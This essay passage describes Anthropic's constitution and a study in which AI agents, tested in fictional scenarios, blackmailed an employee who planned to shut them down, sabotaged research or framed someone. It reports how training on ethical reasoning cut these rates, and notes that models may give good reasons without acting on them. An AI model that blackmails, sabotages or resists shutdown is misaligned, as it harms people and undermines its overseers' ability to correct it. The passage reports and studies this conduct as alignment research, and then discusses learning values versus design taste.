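Developers who want to give an AI model particular values can write down their reasons instead of relying on behaviour. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces a document that the company uses in training its model Claude. The document describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude and explains why.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons make a difference. They used three fictional situations in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail story, the agent reads in a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

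Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in an average of 22% of runs. The researchers then trained versions of it on different sets of conversations:

| Added training data | Tokens | Wrongdoing in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
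| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the model in the training conversations always resists the temptation. The researchers got the better reasoning by giving the model that wrote the answers extra instructions, such as to think carefully and act openly, which they removed before training. The results were similar when they cut the sets to equal numbers of conversations. Training on about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour had a small effect, but the effect was large when the examples explained the same behaviour better.

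The advice conversations are less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Their effect depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of wrongdoing was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran audits in which an automated system looked for misconduct in a wider range of situations. Training on temptations like those in the tests didn't reduce misconduct in these audits. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall. After training on test-like temptations, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

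In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions and weren't written to resemble the tests. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is the best evidence so far that a learner can get more from a choice together with its reasons than from the choice alone. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons, because the conversations without extra instructions also contained some reasoning, and the rewritten advice may have differed in its recommendations and tone. Training another version on explanations of the same length but unrelated to ethics would show how much the content matters. The reasons also came from a standard that people had deliberately written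 down, whereas someone training a model on public code would first have to find or invent the reasons.

The study by Kutasov and colleagues also doesn't show that the problem is solved. Lindsey, who leads research at Anthropic on the inner workings of its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, since some kinds of training carried over to new situations and others didn't, and their audits could cover only some of the situations a model will meet.

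A model can also learn to give good reasons without acting on them. The explanations in the training conversations were written for the user, and people's explanations of their own choices are often unreliable too. Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text is a less complete guide to their thinking. Researchers therefore also examine activity inside a model when they investigate misconduct. This gives them evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who saw only behaviour, didn't have.

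### Where the comparison with software breaks down

With software, an observer usually knows a good deal about the goal. The chess club wants a site that stays up and costs little, so the observer can measure how well the volunteer pursues that goal, for example by comparing crashes and bills across many clubs. The observer doesn't need to rule out that the volunteer wants crashes but is bad at causing them, because crashes are bad for the club whatever the volunteer wants.

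Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises because both the goal and the planner are unknown, so their theorem is a weaker objection to learning design taste than to learning values. The larger obstacles for taste are practical, such as lost projects and unrecorded bills, and researchers could overcome some of them by collecting better data. They can also ask the volunteer why there are two machines, or have agents build the rejected design and try to extend it.

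Philosophers disagree about whether values have a comparable outside check. Some hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, so a whole society can be wrong about what is good. Even if they are right, there is no agreed way to detect such facts. Others hold that the standard lies in people's own attitudes, perhaps after they have thought carefully and made their principles and judgements fit together, a state John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. On this view, the check is what people would conclude after enough thought, but that may depend on where they start and whose arguments they hear first.

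The difference is smaller than it may seem, because many things people value are means to something else. Someone who takes a medicine to get well can find out whether it works, just as a developer can find out whether a second machine prevents crashes. A helper could learn a lot about such choices from their results. The dispute is mainly about what people want for its own sake, as when someone must decide whether to give up a risky sport for a longer life.

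Design taste also depends partly on values. Server logs can show that a second machine costing $240 would prevent two crashes a year on a chess club's tournament evenings, but not whether preventing them is worth the money to the club. Its members have to decide that, and another club with the same traffic and budget might reasonably decide differently.
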